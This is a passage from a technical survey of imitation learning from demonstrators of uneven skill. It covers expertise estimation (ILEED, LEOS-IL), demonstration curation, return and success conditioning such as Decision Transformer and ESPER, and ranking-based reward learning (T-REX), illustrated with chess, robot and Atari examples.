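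The data may not determine the expertise levels exactly. Suppose that in a position with ten legal moves, player A makes the best move 82 percent of the time and each other move 2 percent. Player B makes the best move 28 percent of the time and each other move 8 percent. If the optimal policy always makes the best move, A has an expertise of 0.8 and B of 0.2. But the same frequencies would arise if the optimal policy were to play exactly as A does, with A at 1 and B at 0.25. Even unlimited records from this position could not distinguish these explanations, although A ranks above B in both.

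Beliaev and colleagues prove that training can recover the optimal policy if the correct state descriptions are known and states share skills in a way that rules out alternative explanations. In practice, ILEED has to learn the state descriptions too. The proof also assumes that demonstrators follow the blend model.

The ILEED experiments cover both simulated noise and real people. In a simple grid game with obstacles, each of ten simulated demonstrators mixed a trained policy with random moves. When one demonstrator was 99 percent reliable and the other nine were almost entirely random, ILEED scored 0.91 and plain cloning 0.18. When all ten were 99 percent reliable, ILEED still led by 0.94 to 0.63, so much of its advantage in this game must come from something other than sorting good demonstrators from bad ones.

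For real operators, they used robomimic's Square task and compared ILEED with the published results for cloning with memory:

| Training data | Cloning with memory | ILEED |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | 39% | 47% |
| Okay | 45% | 53% |
| Better | 66% | 73% |
| Worse and okay | 55% | 59% |
| Worse and better | 73% | 77% |
| Okay and better | 74% | 77% |
| All six operators | 78% | 78% |

ILEED gained 7 or 8 points when both operators had the same quality label, 3 or 4 points on the mixed sets, and nothing on the full set. If its advantage came from detecting differences in skill, we would expect larger gains on the mixed and full sets than on the same-label sets. The larger sets may leave less room for improvement, and each figure averages only three runs. Still, the results are only weak evidence that ILEED sorted these operators by skill.

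A test on Lichess games provides better evidence that the method can rank people. The researchers used endgames with only kings and pawns, divided the players into five groups by rating, and treated each group as one demonstrator. The estimated expertise levels rose from 0.921 for the weakest group to 0.933 for the strongest, and all five were in the right order, although the top two were almost equal.

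These tests used one expertise level per demonstrator, because letting the level vary by state did not improve performance. Differences in expertise across states mattered in a simulated test with three grid games, where each demonstrator was an expert in one game and played almost at random in the other two. The best demonstrator averaged 0.44 over the three games, while ILEED reached 0.70 by learning each game mainly from its expert. When the demonstrators played well half the time in the other two games, ILEED scored 0.86, below the best demonstrator's 0.90.

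VILD, the method by Tangkaratt and colleagues, also uses demonstrators' identities to estimate their expertise. It assumes that every demonstrator selects the optimal action but may execute a different one. Suppose two operators aim for the same point, and one typically misses by 1 centimeter and the other by 5. If their errors follow bell curves around the target, the best estimate of the target gives the first operator's position 25 times as much weight, because each weight is inversely proportional to the square of the operator's typical error.

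VILD uses its estimates to learn a reward function, then uses that function to train a policy by trial and error. Tangkaratt and colleagues chose this approach to avoid the growing errors that a cloned policy makes in unfamiliar states. ILEED needs no trial and error, so it can be used where that would be dangerous or expensive, but its policies are still prone to growing errors in unfamiliar states. Both methods model poor demonstrators as noisy versions of good ones.

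### When weak demonstrators agree

When demonstrators' skill isn't labeled, these methods infer it from how consistently each person acts and how closely they agree with the others. This works when good demonstrators make similar choices and poor ones make different mistakes, but it fails when poor demonstrators make the same mistake.

Suppose five players each supply the same number of records for a position with ten legal moves. Four weak players make the same blunder 82 percent of the time and each of the other nine moves 2 percent of the time. One strong player makes the best move 82 percent of the time and each of the others 2 percent of the time. Plain cloning gives the blunder a probability of 66 percent and the best move 18 percent.

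If ILEED estimates expertise from this position alone, it can explain the data in several ways:

| Explanation | Average log-probability |
|---|---|
| The blunder is optimal, and the strong player moves at random | −1.15 |
| Everyone is an expert following the same mixed policy | −1.21 |
| The best move is optimal, and the four weak players move at random | −2.02 |

Training maximizes the value, so it settles on the explanation in which the blunder is optimal. The strong player's estimated expertise falls to zero, and the learned policy blunders at least 82 percent of the time. It plays the best move at most 2 percent of the time, far less often than plain cloning does. As with a simple vote, more records would not help. Evidence from other positions might raise the strong player's estimated expertise, but the other four players would still outvote him here unless that evidence also showed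 them to be almost random.

*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the random choice with a weak policy that favors particular actions. In this model, a fraction $\alpha_i$ of demonstrator $i$'s data comes from an optimal policy and the rest from one weak policy that all the demonstrators share. A network learns to predict which demonstrator recorded each state-action pair. If one demonstrator supplies mostly optimal actions and another mostly weak ones, these predictions help separate the two kinds of behavior.

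The guesses cannot show which kind is better, because the model explains the data equally well if the labels "optimal" and "weak" are swapped and every $\alpha_i$ is replaced with $1-\alpha_i$. The researchers therefore ask an expert to label a few pairs. They used five labels in their main experiments, but one worked about as well. In the chess example, under the same model, one label on the blunder would add information that no number of unlabeled games contains.

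LEOS-IL was tested with six simulated demonstrators on four simulated movement tasks. Each demonstrator's data mixed actions from a fully trained policy with actions from an early version of the same policy. The fully trained policy supplied between 10 and 90 percent of each demonstrator's actions. On Ant, where a four-legged body has to walk, the fully trained policy scored 6,766 and the early one 1,266. Plain cloning scored 1,342, ILEED 1,428 and LEOS-IL 6,085. On two of the other three tasks, ILEED scored below plain cloning.

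LEOS-IL has an advantage in this comparison because it practices in the simulator, while ILEED and plain cloning use only the recorded demonstrations. But the best of three other methods that also practiced scored only 1,744 on Ant, so practice alone does not explain the result. The larger reason is probably that the weak demonstrations contained consistent habits, which ILEED's model treats as random noise.

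Pan and colleagues also ran a harder test in which only 5 to 15 percent of each demonstrator's actions were optimal. At first, only about half the Ant actions that LEOS-IL labeled optimal were optimal. After it practiced and updated its labels, 98 percent were, and it scored 5,932. But all the weak actions in these experiments came from a single policy, and a group of people with several different bad habits would not fit the model as well.

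### Judging demonstrations by their effect on the policy

A skillful demonstration can still be a bad training example. In the earlier experiment with a block outside the robot's view, judging the operator's skill would not have revealed the problem, but running the trained policy did.

An engineer could measure a demonstration's effect by training with and without it, but this would require a new policy for every demonstration. An *influence function* estimates the effect from a single trained policy. Let $J$ be the policy's expected return, let $\ell_k$ be the log-probability of demonstration $k$, and let $H$ be the matrix that describes the curvature of the training loss. If the demonstration's weight rises slightly, the expected return changes in proportion to

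$$I_k = \nabla J^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_k,$$

where the gradients are taken with respect to the network's parameters. The value is positive when fitting the demonstration more closely would raise the return, and negative when it would lower it. Trial runs of the policy provide an estimate of $\nabla J$.

*CUPID* (2025) applies influence functions to diffusion policies, with experiments on robomimic and a real Franka robot arm. One experiment tests whether data curated with one policy also help train another robot model, π0.

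*Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) presents Demo-SCORE, a method that uses a robot's own attempts at a task to estimate which demonstrations are unsuitable and removes them before the final training. The paper reports that the resulting policies were significantly more reliable than policies trained on every demonstration, in both simulated and real tasks.

Both methods can detect a mistake that all the demonstrators share, because they judge by results rather than by agreement among demonstrators. They need a robot or simulator to run the policy, and some way to score its attempts. They also learn little about strategies the policy never tries, and the Demo-SCORE paper notes that a policy may fail to reproduce some strategies in the demonstrations. If the data are so poor that the first policy never succeeds, the methods have no successful attempts to learn from, although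 scoring parts of the task sometimes solves this problem.

### What filtering throws away

Filtering demonstrations leaves less data and may also reduce *coverage*, the range of situations they include. Poor demonstrations often contain situations that good ones lack. For example, an unpracticed operator who reaches for a nut and misses usually tries again, which shows the policy what to do after a miss.

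Suppose a policy misses its first grasp with probability $m$ and then recovers with probability $r$. If a miss is the only way to fail, its success rate is

$$1 - m(1-r).$$

A policy that has a 30 percent chance of missing and a 50 percent chance of recovering from a miss succeeds 85 percent of the time. If filtering lowers the chance of missing to 20 percent but removes every example of a recovery, success falls to 80 percent, assuming the policy cannot recover without examples. Under that assumption, filtering out all the recoveries raises the success rate only if it cuts the chance of missing by more than half.

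Chen and colleagues compared several filters on robomimic recordings of real operators. They had no working copy of L2D, a method that learns to detect poor demonstrations, so they used robomimic's own labels to keep only the "better" and "okay" operators. The table again gives relative changes for cloning with memory:

| Method | Data used | Change in success |
|---|---|---|
| Keep "better" and "okay" operators | 52% | −12.4% |
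| PUBC | 89% | −18.6% |
| ILEED | 100% | +1.0% |
| S2I | 100% | +21.2% |

Even with correct labels, dropping the worst operators reduced success, by an amount that depended heavily on the task and the size of the data set. For diffusion policies that received exact object positions, it lowered the best success rate from 95 to 54 percent on Lift (a simple task, with 10 demonstrations), from 82 to 80 percent on Can (30 demonstrations), and from 50 to 37 percent on Square (50 demonstrations).

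Chen and colleagues say that poor demonstrations help by widening the range of states the policy sees, but their comparison can't separate this benefit from the benefit of more data. PUBC removed only about a tenth of the data yet did more damage than the filter that removed almost half, so which records are removed must matter as well as how many. Chen and colleagues describe PUBC as selecting individual state-action pairs, whereas Wang and colleagues accept or reject whole episodes. This difference may be one reason PUBC did more damage.

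PUBC succeeded in its original tests, where the data included so many episodes from a skilled computer policy that the filter could discard the others and still leave enough to learn from. But in a set of 10 human demonstrations, each one may show a starting position or a correction that no other does.

Poor data can also help in somewhat larger sets. In the Square results above, the success rate of cloning with memory rose from 74 to 78 percent when the "worse" operators' data was added to that of the other four. The difference is within the variation between runs, but there is no sign that the extra data did harm. Guo and colleagues found that adding worse operators' recordings to a set of better ones raised success.

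Outside robotics, *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) studied records of students using a tutoring program and of patients receiving medical care. Adding lower-quality records made the learned policies worse when the training method ignored quality, but improved them when the method ranked the records by quality.

Some newer methods try to keep the useful part of a poor demonstration. *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (2026) uses poor demonstrations when the noise added during training is very high or very low, and only good ones in between, where the difference in quality probably matters most. After heavy noise, a smooth reach and a shaky one look nearly alike, so the shaky one can still help the policy learn the general direction. At very low noise, the network only has to learn small local corrections, which good and poor movements may share.

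The experiments cover six tasks and four sources of poor data: noisy movements, differences between simulation and reality, recordings of other tasks, and large mixed collections. The paper reports that the method learned effectively from all four. The method still requires someone to decide beforehand which data are suboptimal.

*Beyond the Teacher* (Saharsh, Sonkar and colleagues, 2026) corrects poor demonstrations toward a good one. The method scores each recording by qualities such as smoothness, symmetry and whether a repeated movement returns to its starting point. It extracts a standard motion from the best recording, then trains a network to adjust all the recordings toward it. The researchers tested it on a real Franka arm that wiped surfaces, wove and moved objects, with as few as four demonstrations. The evidence on their project page is plotted paths and a video. Repeated movements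 suit this approach because each cycle should look much the same. In a task where objects slip or move, the correction could erase the recoveries that made a clumsy demonstration useful.

The best amount of filtering may also change during training. The Demo-SCORE paper acknowledges that its method can reduce coverage and recommends using it in the last stage, when the aim is the best final performance on a task. A wider range of data may help more in the first stage.

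## Conditioning a policy on high returns or success

Records often include how an episode ended: Lichess stores the result of every game, and a robot's log may show whether the nut ended up on the rod. Engineers can use these results without ranking the demonstrators. In *return conditioning*, they train a policy to predict each action given the return that followed, then request a high return when they run it. This works like Maia-2's skill conditioning, but the extra input is the episode's result instead of the player's rating. In *success conditioning*, they train the policy to imitate only actions from successful episodes. Developers of language models do this when they fine-tune a model on outputs that passed some check.

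### From training to use

The method dates from 2019, when Kumar, Peng and Levine pointed out in *Reward-Conditioned Policies* that a poor record is still a correct demonstration of how to get a poor result. A game lost in 20 moves, for example, shows how to lose in 20 moves. A policy that receives the result as an input can therefore learn from every record without treating them all as equally good. Schmidhuber (2019) and Srivastava et al. (2019) proposed a closely related method, upside-down reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error, often with a network that predicts rewards, whereas the upside-down version takes the reward as an input and predicts the action.

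Kumar and colleagues also train their policy on its own attempts. Before each attempt, the software draws a target return and gives it to the policy. Afterward, it labels every step with the return that actually followed, adds the attempt to the data and retrains the policy by supervised learning. It then shifts the targets toward the highest returns so far. In a second version, the label is the *advantage*, which is the return that followed an action minus the return that a separate network predicted for that state. The second version was more effective, but both were still well behind the best reinforcement learning algorithms of the time.

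Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, left out the practice and trained on fixed records. Their software first computes the *return-to-go* at each step, the sum of all rewards from that step to the end of the episode:

$$\hat R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}.$$

It then writes each episode as a sequence of returns-to-go, states and actions. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learns to predict each action from what comes before it in the sequence. To run the policy, an engineer supplies a starting state and a target return. After each action, the software lowers the target by the reward received. If the target is 10 and the first action earns 3, the next target is 7.

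Some of their tests used records from two demonstrators of unequal skill. The demonstrators were computer policies controlling simulated bodies. A score of 100 matches an expert policy.

| Simulated body | Cloning, mid-level policy's data | Decision Transformer, same data | Cloning, mid-level and expert data | Decision Transformer, same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 43.1 | 42.6 | 59.9 | 86.8 |
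| Hopper | 63.9 | 67.6 | 79.6 | 107.6 |
| Walker | 77.3 | 74.0 | 36.6 | 108.1 |

Return conditioning made little difference when one mid-level policy supplied all the data. When half the data came from an expert, it raised the score to near the expert's level or above it. Conditioning seems to work mainly by picking out the expert's records.

A comparison with simple filtering supports this reading. Chen, Lu and colleagues cloned only the 10, 25 or 40 percent of the data with the highest returns. On most tasks, the Decision Transformer performed about as well as the best of the resulting policies. Filtering requires someone to find the right percentage by running these policies. The Decision Transformer trains on all the data, but someone still has to choose a target return, which can be just as hard.

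### Conditioning as reweighting

Bayes' rule shows what a conditioned policy learns. Let $o$ be the requested outcome, such as a win or a return of 10. With plenty of data, training on the mixture policy $\bar\pi$ produces

$$P(a \mid s, o) = \frac{P(a, o \mid s)}{P(o \mid s)} = \bar\pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(o \mid s, a)}{P(o \mid s)}.$$

The denominator is the same for every action, so the conditioned policy is proportional to how often demonstrators took the action multiplied by how often the outcome followed it. This is a form of weighted cloning in which each action's weight is how often the outcome followed. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) derive this formula for the Decision Transformer and similar methods in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*

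This example uses the chess position from the earlier sections, but with a slightly less damaging blunder. Players go on to win 60 percent of games after the best move, 20 percent after the blunder and 40 percent after the other moves.

| Move | Share of all records | Chance of winning | Share × chance | Share of winning records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best move | 35% | 60% | 21.0% | 53% |
| Tempting blunder | 38% | 20% | 7.6% | 19% |
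| Other moves | 27% | 40% | 10.8% | 27% |

Conditioning on a win raises the best move's share from 35 to 53 percent and cuts the blunder's from 38 to 19 percent. The best move is now the most likely one, so lowering the temperature helps, whereas before it made the clone blunder every time. Like the methods that score demonstrations by their effect on the policy, conditioning on results can expose an error that most demonstrators share. But conditioning only reweights each move's share by its chance of winning, so if nobody ever plays the best move, its share stays at zero.

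The chance of winning after a move also depends on who made it. Suppose two opening moves are equally good, but strong players choose the queen's pawn 80 percent of the time and weak players 20 percent. Strong players win 60 percent of their games and weak players 30 percent, whichever move they choose. If strong players supply 30 percent of the records, the queen's pawn appears in 38 percent of all games but 48 percent of wins. Conditioning on a win partly selects for strong players, whose share rises from 30 percent of all games to 46 percent of wins.

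This helps a clone that is given all the moves so far. After a queen's pawn opening, it mostly copies strong players, who supply 63 percent of those games, and gets better results. A clone that is given only the current position loses this benefit whenever games with different openings reach the same position.

### Success conditioning as a cautious improvement

The reweighting formula does not say how much better the conditioned policy will be. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, found an exact answer for tasks that end in success or failure. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the chance of success after action $a$ in state $s$, if the original policy chooses all later actions. He defines the *action-influence* of a state as

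$$\mathcal I(s) = \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of } Q(s,a)}{\text{mean of } Q(s,a)}\right)^2,$$

where the actions vary as they do under the original policy. It is large when the choice of action has a large effect on the chance of success, and zero when every action is equally good or when the original policy always takes the same one.

In the chess position, the mean is 0.394 and the standard deviation is 0.171, so the influence is 0.188. Russo proves that this number equals the relative improvement from using the conditioned policy for one move, so the chance of winning rises by 18.8 percent, from 39.4 to 46.8 percent. The strong players would win 52 percent of the time from this position, so the clone recovers more than half of the gap between the average player and the strong ones, even though its training data don't identify the strong players.

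The same number also equals the size of the change in the policy. If $\pi_+$ is the conditioned policy and $\pi_0$ the original, the measure of change is the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\pi_+ \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi_+(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)} - 1\right)^2.$$

Russo calls the three-way equality the action-influence identity. Engineers can use it to check for improvement without running the new policy, by comparing the old and new policies on recorded states. If the two barely differ, the new policy is barely an improvement.

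He also shows that success conditioning solves an optimization problem. Among all policies within a certain chi-squared distance of the original, the conditioned policy has the highest estimated improvement, and the data determine that distance. Chi-squared distance heavily penalizes moving probability onto rare actions. Suppose one player in a thousand plays a move that always wins, while every other move wins 40 percent of the time. After conditioning, the always-winning move has a probability of only about 0.25 percent.

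With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the conditioned policy succeeds at least as often as the original, but the improvement may be tiny. Russo gives the example of two slot-machine arms that pay out 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time. If a policy pulls each arm half the time, it succeeds 50 percent of the time. The better arm produces 50.5 percent of those successes, so the conditioned policy pulls it 50.5 percent of the time. This raises the success rate from 50 to 50.005 percent, an increase only 1 percent as large as the one from always pulling the better arm.

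Repeating the process helps if the new policy can collect its own records. In the chess position, a second round would raise the probability of the best move to 68 percent and cut that of the blunder to 8 percent, if the chances of winning after each move stay the same. Russo warns that repeated rounds could stall, because nothing forces the policy to keep trying different actions. His improvement guarantee also doesn't account for errors from limited data and imperfect networks. When the records come from several demonstrators, the state must include the history of the episode, as the opening example illustrates.

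Tasks with more than two possible results need a definition of success. Russo shows that the guarantee still holds if returns lie between 0 and 1 and each episode counts as a success with probability equal to its return. A drawn chess game would count as a success half the time. Engineers more often set a threshold return and count every episode above it as a success.

The choice of threshold can speed up learning or reverse it. In Russo's example, a policy chooses evenly among 100 arms. One arm usually gives a reward close to its average of 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5 but often give rewards close to 0 or 1. With a threshold of 0.8, the good arm succeeds 92 percent of the time and a typical other arm about 30 percent, so conditioning strongly favors the good arm. With a threshold of 0.99, the good arm succeeds only 1.5 percent of the time and a typical other arm about 6 percent. Conditioning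 then makes the policy worse, because it favors the arms whose rewards vary most.

### Luck mistaken for skill

A high return can come from a good action or from a lucky result. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate the problem with a choice among three actions, each taken in a third of the data. One action always earns 1. The other two are gambles that lose on average. One of these gambles earns 1 half the time but averages −2.5.

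If an engineer requests a return of 1, two thirds of the matching records contain the safe action and one third contain this gamble. The conditioned policy copies those proportions and averages −2.5 × ⅓ + 1 × ⅔, or about −0.17. More data would not change this, because the request excludes the games in which the gamble lost.

*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives a more extreme case. One action returns 100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, so it averages 1. The other always returns 10. A policy conditioned on a return of 100 always takes the first action. If the demonstrators chose each action half the time, they averaged 5.5, so conditioning on the highest possible return made the policy much worse than its data. Russo's labeling rule would instead count every return of 100 and a tenth of the returns of 10 as successes. A policy conditioned on success would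 then take the reliable action 91 percent of the time and average about 9.2.

Lucky successes from a bad action can also keep the policy from favoring a good action that demonstrators seldom try. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, demonstrators take a good action 10 percent of the time, and it succeeds 90 percent of the time. Otherwise they take a bad action, which succeeds 10 percent of the time. Each action supplies half the successes, so a policy conditioned on success chooses each half the time. It succeeds 50 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the demonstrators and 90 percent for always taking the good action.

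Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove a general limit on how far a policy can fall short of the return requested. Let $H$ be the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest chance that a step turns out differently from its usual result, and let $\alpha$ be the smallest share of recorded episodes, from any starting state, that earned the requested return. Then

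$$\text{requested return} - \text{expected return} \le \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2.$$

When nothing is random, $\epsilon$ is zero and the policy gets the return the engineer requested. But a little randomness can make the guarantee useless. With 10 steps, a one-in-a-thousand chance of an unusual result and a target that 1 percent of episodes reached, the limit is 10.2, which is more than the highest possible return.

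Return conditioning's early successes did not reveal this problem. Paster and colleagues note that the usual tests, which use simulated bodies and Atari games, involve little or no chance, so an action sequence that worked once will usually work again.

The proposed fix, ESPER, replaces each episode's return with the average return of similar episodes. One network sorts the episodes into clusters. A second network learns to predict the next state with the cluster as an input, while the first learns to assign clusters that don't improve that prediction. The clusters therefore cannot separate lucky episodes from unlucky ones. The first network must also help predict the demonstrators' actions, which stops it from putting every episode in one cluster. In the gambling example, the clusters correspond to the three actions, and requesting an average return of 1 selects only the safe action.

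In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, ESPER won about 81 percent of games at its best, compared with 57 percent for return conditioning and 70 percent for conservative Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method for fixed data. Return conditioning did no better with 5 million recorded steps than with a twentieth as many. ESPER also won nearly every game of Connect Four against an opponent that played partly at random. The size of its advantage over return conditioning in that game is unclear because the paper gives return conditioning's best average score as 0.8 in one place and 0.2 in another.

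Paster and colleagues acknowledge that ESPER may fail if the second network cannot learn to predict the environment, and that its results vary with the training settings and the clusters it finds. Yang and colleagues add that ESPER ignores randomness in the rewards. It can also confuse two ways of acting that have the same average return, because both get the same label.

Dichotomy of Control replaces the return label with a list of numbers, $z$, that a network produces to summarize the rest of each episode. $z$ is constrained to carry no information about the next reward or the next state beyond what the history and the chosen action already provide. The label can therefore record which arm a demonstrator pulled but not whether it gave a reward. To act, the software samples many possible labels, predicts the average return for each and gives the policy the one with the highest prediction.

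On the problem with a good action that demonstrators seldom try, Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible result from 1,000 records, while return conditioning still chose the two actions about equally often. Yang and colleagues also tested both methods on FrozenLake, a game in which a character crosses a slippery grid. When the data came from a fairly good policy, the methods did about equally well. When 70 percent of the recorded actions were random, return conditioning did little better than plain cloning, while Dichotomy of Control still learned reasonable policies. Its theoretical guarantee assumes perfect training, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not solve the problem of combining the good parts of different episodes.

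### Good parts of different episodes

Suppose three operators each complete a task in two halves and pass through the same state in the middle.

| Operator | Reward in first half | Reward in second half | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The best possible combination is C's first half followed by B's second half, for a return of 11. A policy conditioned on a return of 8, the highest in the data, copies A's first half and earns 6. Its remaining target is 2, so it copies A's second half too. No recorded episode earned 11, so requesting 11 gives the policy no example to follow.

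Researchers call this missing ability *stitching*. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes its absence as the central limitation of the Decision Transformer. Stitching matters for uneven demonstrators because one person may be best at grasping and another at placing. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that return conditioning cannot stitch in general, even with unlimited data.

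When good episodes are possible but rare, the amount of data needed can be enormous. If demonstrators choose correctly 10 percent of the time at each of ten independent steps, only one episode in 10 billion is correct throughout. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, with no randomness in the environment, the number of episodes required grows tenfold with every two additional steps. Methods based on *dynamic programming* avoid this problem by estimating the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. They need examples of the individual steps, but not of a whole successful episode.

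In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a fix called R²CSL. In each state, it conditions the policy on the highest return-to-go that the data contain from that state, rather than on what remains of the original target. In the example, the policy starts with A, whose return of 8 is the highest. In the middle state, the highest return-to-go is B's 4, so the policy switches to B and earns 10 in total.

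It still does not reach 11, because C's poor second half lowers the return recorded for its start. Liu and colleagues therefore describe an extended version that relabels the records first. Working backward, it replaces C's initial return-to-go with 7 + 4 = 11, so the policy starts like C and finishes like B. They prove that in an environment without randomness, enough rounds of relabeling recover the best policy that the recorded actions allow. The extension closely resembles dynamic programming.

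In large tasks, few states recur exactly, so a network has to estimate the highest return-to-go. One version of R²CSL does this by estimating a high percentile of the returns, and the right percentile depends on how rare the useful records are. In a small test maze, no recorded path led from the bottom starting point to the goal, but paths from another starting point did. When 10 percent of the records reached the goal, aiming for the 95th percentile worked and the 85th failed. When only 1 percent did, the policy needed the 99th, and the 90th failed.

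Results were much weaker on harder mazes, where a simulated four-legged robot must walk to a goal. On the two medium-sized data sets, the Decision Transformer scored 0, and adding R²CSL raised the scores only to between 1 and 4. On one of these sets, a version that also learned the values of actions by dynamic programming scored about 50. The simple form of R²CSL therefore contributed little to joining long paths, and most of the improvement came from dynamic programming, a standard reinforcement learning technique.

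### Requests for returns absent from the data

The formula from Bayes' rule is undefined for a return that no demonstrator achieved, because the numerator and denominator are both zero. A network will still output an action, by extrapolating whatever pattern it learned from lower returns.

Liu and colleagues show that this can work very poorly. They trained RvS, a simpler relative of the Decision Transformer, and requested returns 70, 90 and 110 percent of the way from a random policy's return to an expert's. The last column gives results for the percentile version of R²CSL, built on the same network.

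| Data | 70% | 90% | 110% | R²CSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, mid-level policy | 43.1 | 36.8 | 25.5 | 42.2 |
| Hopper, mid-level policy | 52.1 | 47.9 | 38.5 | 53.0 |
| Hopper, mid-level and expert | 65.0 | 96.2 | 106.5 | 100.8 |
| Walker, mid-level and expert | 65.1 | 69.2 | 106.2 | 105.2 |

When the data came only from a mid-level policy, requesting a higher return lowered the score on HalfCheetah from 43 to 25. When the data included an expert, higher requests raised the score. An engineer who does not know how good the best demonstrators are must run the policy to find out whether a higher request will help.

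R²CSL performed about as well as the best of the three requests on all four data sets, without anyone having to choose a target. Across nine data sets, its scores totaled 602, compared with 524 for the best single request. The gain was much smaller with the Decision Transformer's network, where the total rose from 673 to 688.

This repair makes the problem of luck harder to avoid, because R²CSL conditions the policy on the highest recorded return from a state, which in a random environment is likely to be a lucky one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this type can fail in such environments, and that the policy their method aims for can be arbitrarily far from the best one. None of the three repairs has solved both the luck problem and the stitching problem.

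### Advantage conditioning in a large robot model

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, has applied advantage conditioning on a much larger scale. The result, $\pi^*_{0.6}$ (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction as input and outputs robot movements. The company first trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, covering many tasks and several kinds of robot.

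A second network, the value function, uses the current images and the instruction to predict how many steps remain until the task succeeds. The software compares this prediction before and after each recorded stretch of movement. If the robot made more progress than predicted, the action has a high advantage. A fumbled grasp, which sets the task back, has a low advantage. The software labels each action "good" or "bad" based on its advantage, and the policy learns to predict the recorded actions given that label. When the robot is working, the policy always receives the "good" label.

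Like S2I, advantage conditioning evaluates the parts of a recording separately, so a clumsy operator can still supply good examples. Amin and colleagues chose the method partly because it keeps the bad parts in the training set under their own label, whereas filtering or heavy reweighting would mostly discard them.

In the full procedure, called RECAP, the robot then practices a task. People label each attempt as a success or failure, and an operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. Engineers use these records to update the value function and then the policy, and can repeat the cycle. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) presents this batch training as an alternative to methods that update a large robot model continually and often need many more trials. Batch training also lets engineers test each new version before the robot collects more data.

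On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. The company ran the robot for 13 hours making espresso drinks, and for more than two hours folding unfamiliar laundry in a new home. These are the developer's own results, and they include the effects of practice and human corrections, so they don't show how much conditioning on the original demonstrations alone would have helped.

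Using advantages reduces the problems of return conditioning but does not remove them. The value function's prediction averages over many episodes, but an ordinary movement can still get a good label because a box happened to slide the right way. The prediction also assumes that the robot will continue as the policies in the data did. If every operator finishes a task badly after a certain grasp, the grasp will look worse than it would if the robot could finish well. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that a more elaborate estimator could in principle do better, and say they chose theirs because it was simple and highly reliable.

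## Inferring the goal from ranked or flawed demonstrations

Most of the methods so far copy recorded actions, however they weight or label them. An operator who fumbles a nut still shows what he is trying to do, so another approach is to infer the goal and then search for a better way to reach it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) does this by estimating a reward function from the demonstrations, then training a policy by trial and error to maximize that reward.

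Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) usually looks for a reward function under which the recorded behavior is close to the best possible, so it treats mistakes as part of what the demonstrators wanted. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, prove that under one standard method, the learned policy earns exactly the average of the demonstrators' rewards if each supplies the same number of episodes. This is no better than a clone that samples from the mixture. To do better with uneven demonstrators, IRL needs more information, such as a ranking of the demonstrations or a model of how demonstrators go wrong.

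### Learning a reward from rankings

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) introduced T-REX, a method that needs demonstrations ranked from worst to best, but not the actions the demonstrators took.

A neural network gives each state $s$ a predicted reward $\hat r(s)$, and the predicted return of an episode is the sum over its states. Training adjusts the network so that better-ranked episodes have higher sums. If episode $\tau_j$ ranks above episode $\tau_i$, the loss for the pair is

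$$-\log\frac{\exp\sum_{s\in\tau_j}\hat r(s)}{\exp\sum_{s\in\tau_i}\hat r(s)+\exp\sum_{s\in\tau_j}\hat r(s)}.$$

The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the correct ranking. It depends only on the difference between the two sums, as an expected score in the Elo system depends only on the difference between two ratings. If the better episode has a sum of 3 and the worse one a sum of 1, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the sums are swapped, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13.

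T-REX usually compares short excerpts instead of whole episodes, so that a few demonstrations yield many training examples. Once the reward network is trained, it stays fixed while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a new policy to maximize the predicted reward.

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, with 12 demonstrations of each. The demonstrator was a computer player saved at successive stages of its training, and they ranked the demonstrations by true game score. They hid the score and the number of lives on the screen so that the network could not simply read them.

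| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. A form of behavior cloning that, like T-REX, needs no recorded actions scored below the average demonstration in every game. Each T-REX score comes from the best of three training runs, so the results somewhat overstate its typical performance.

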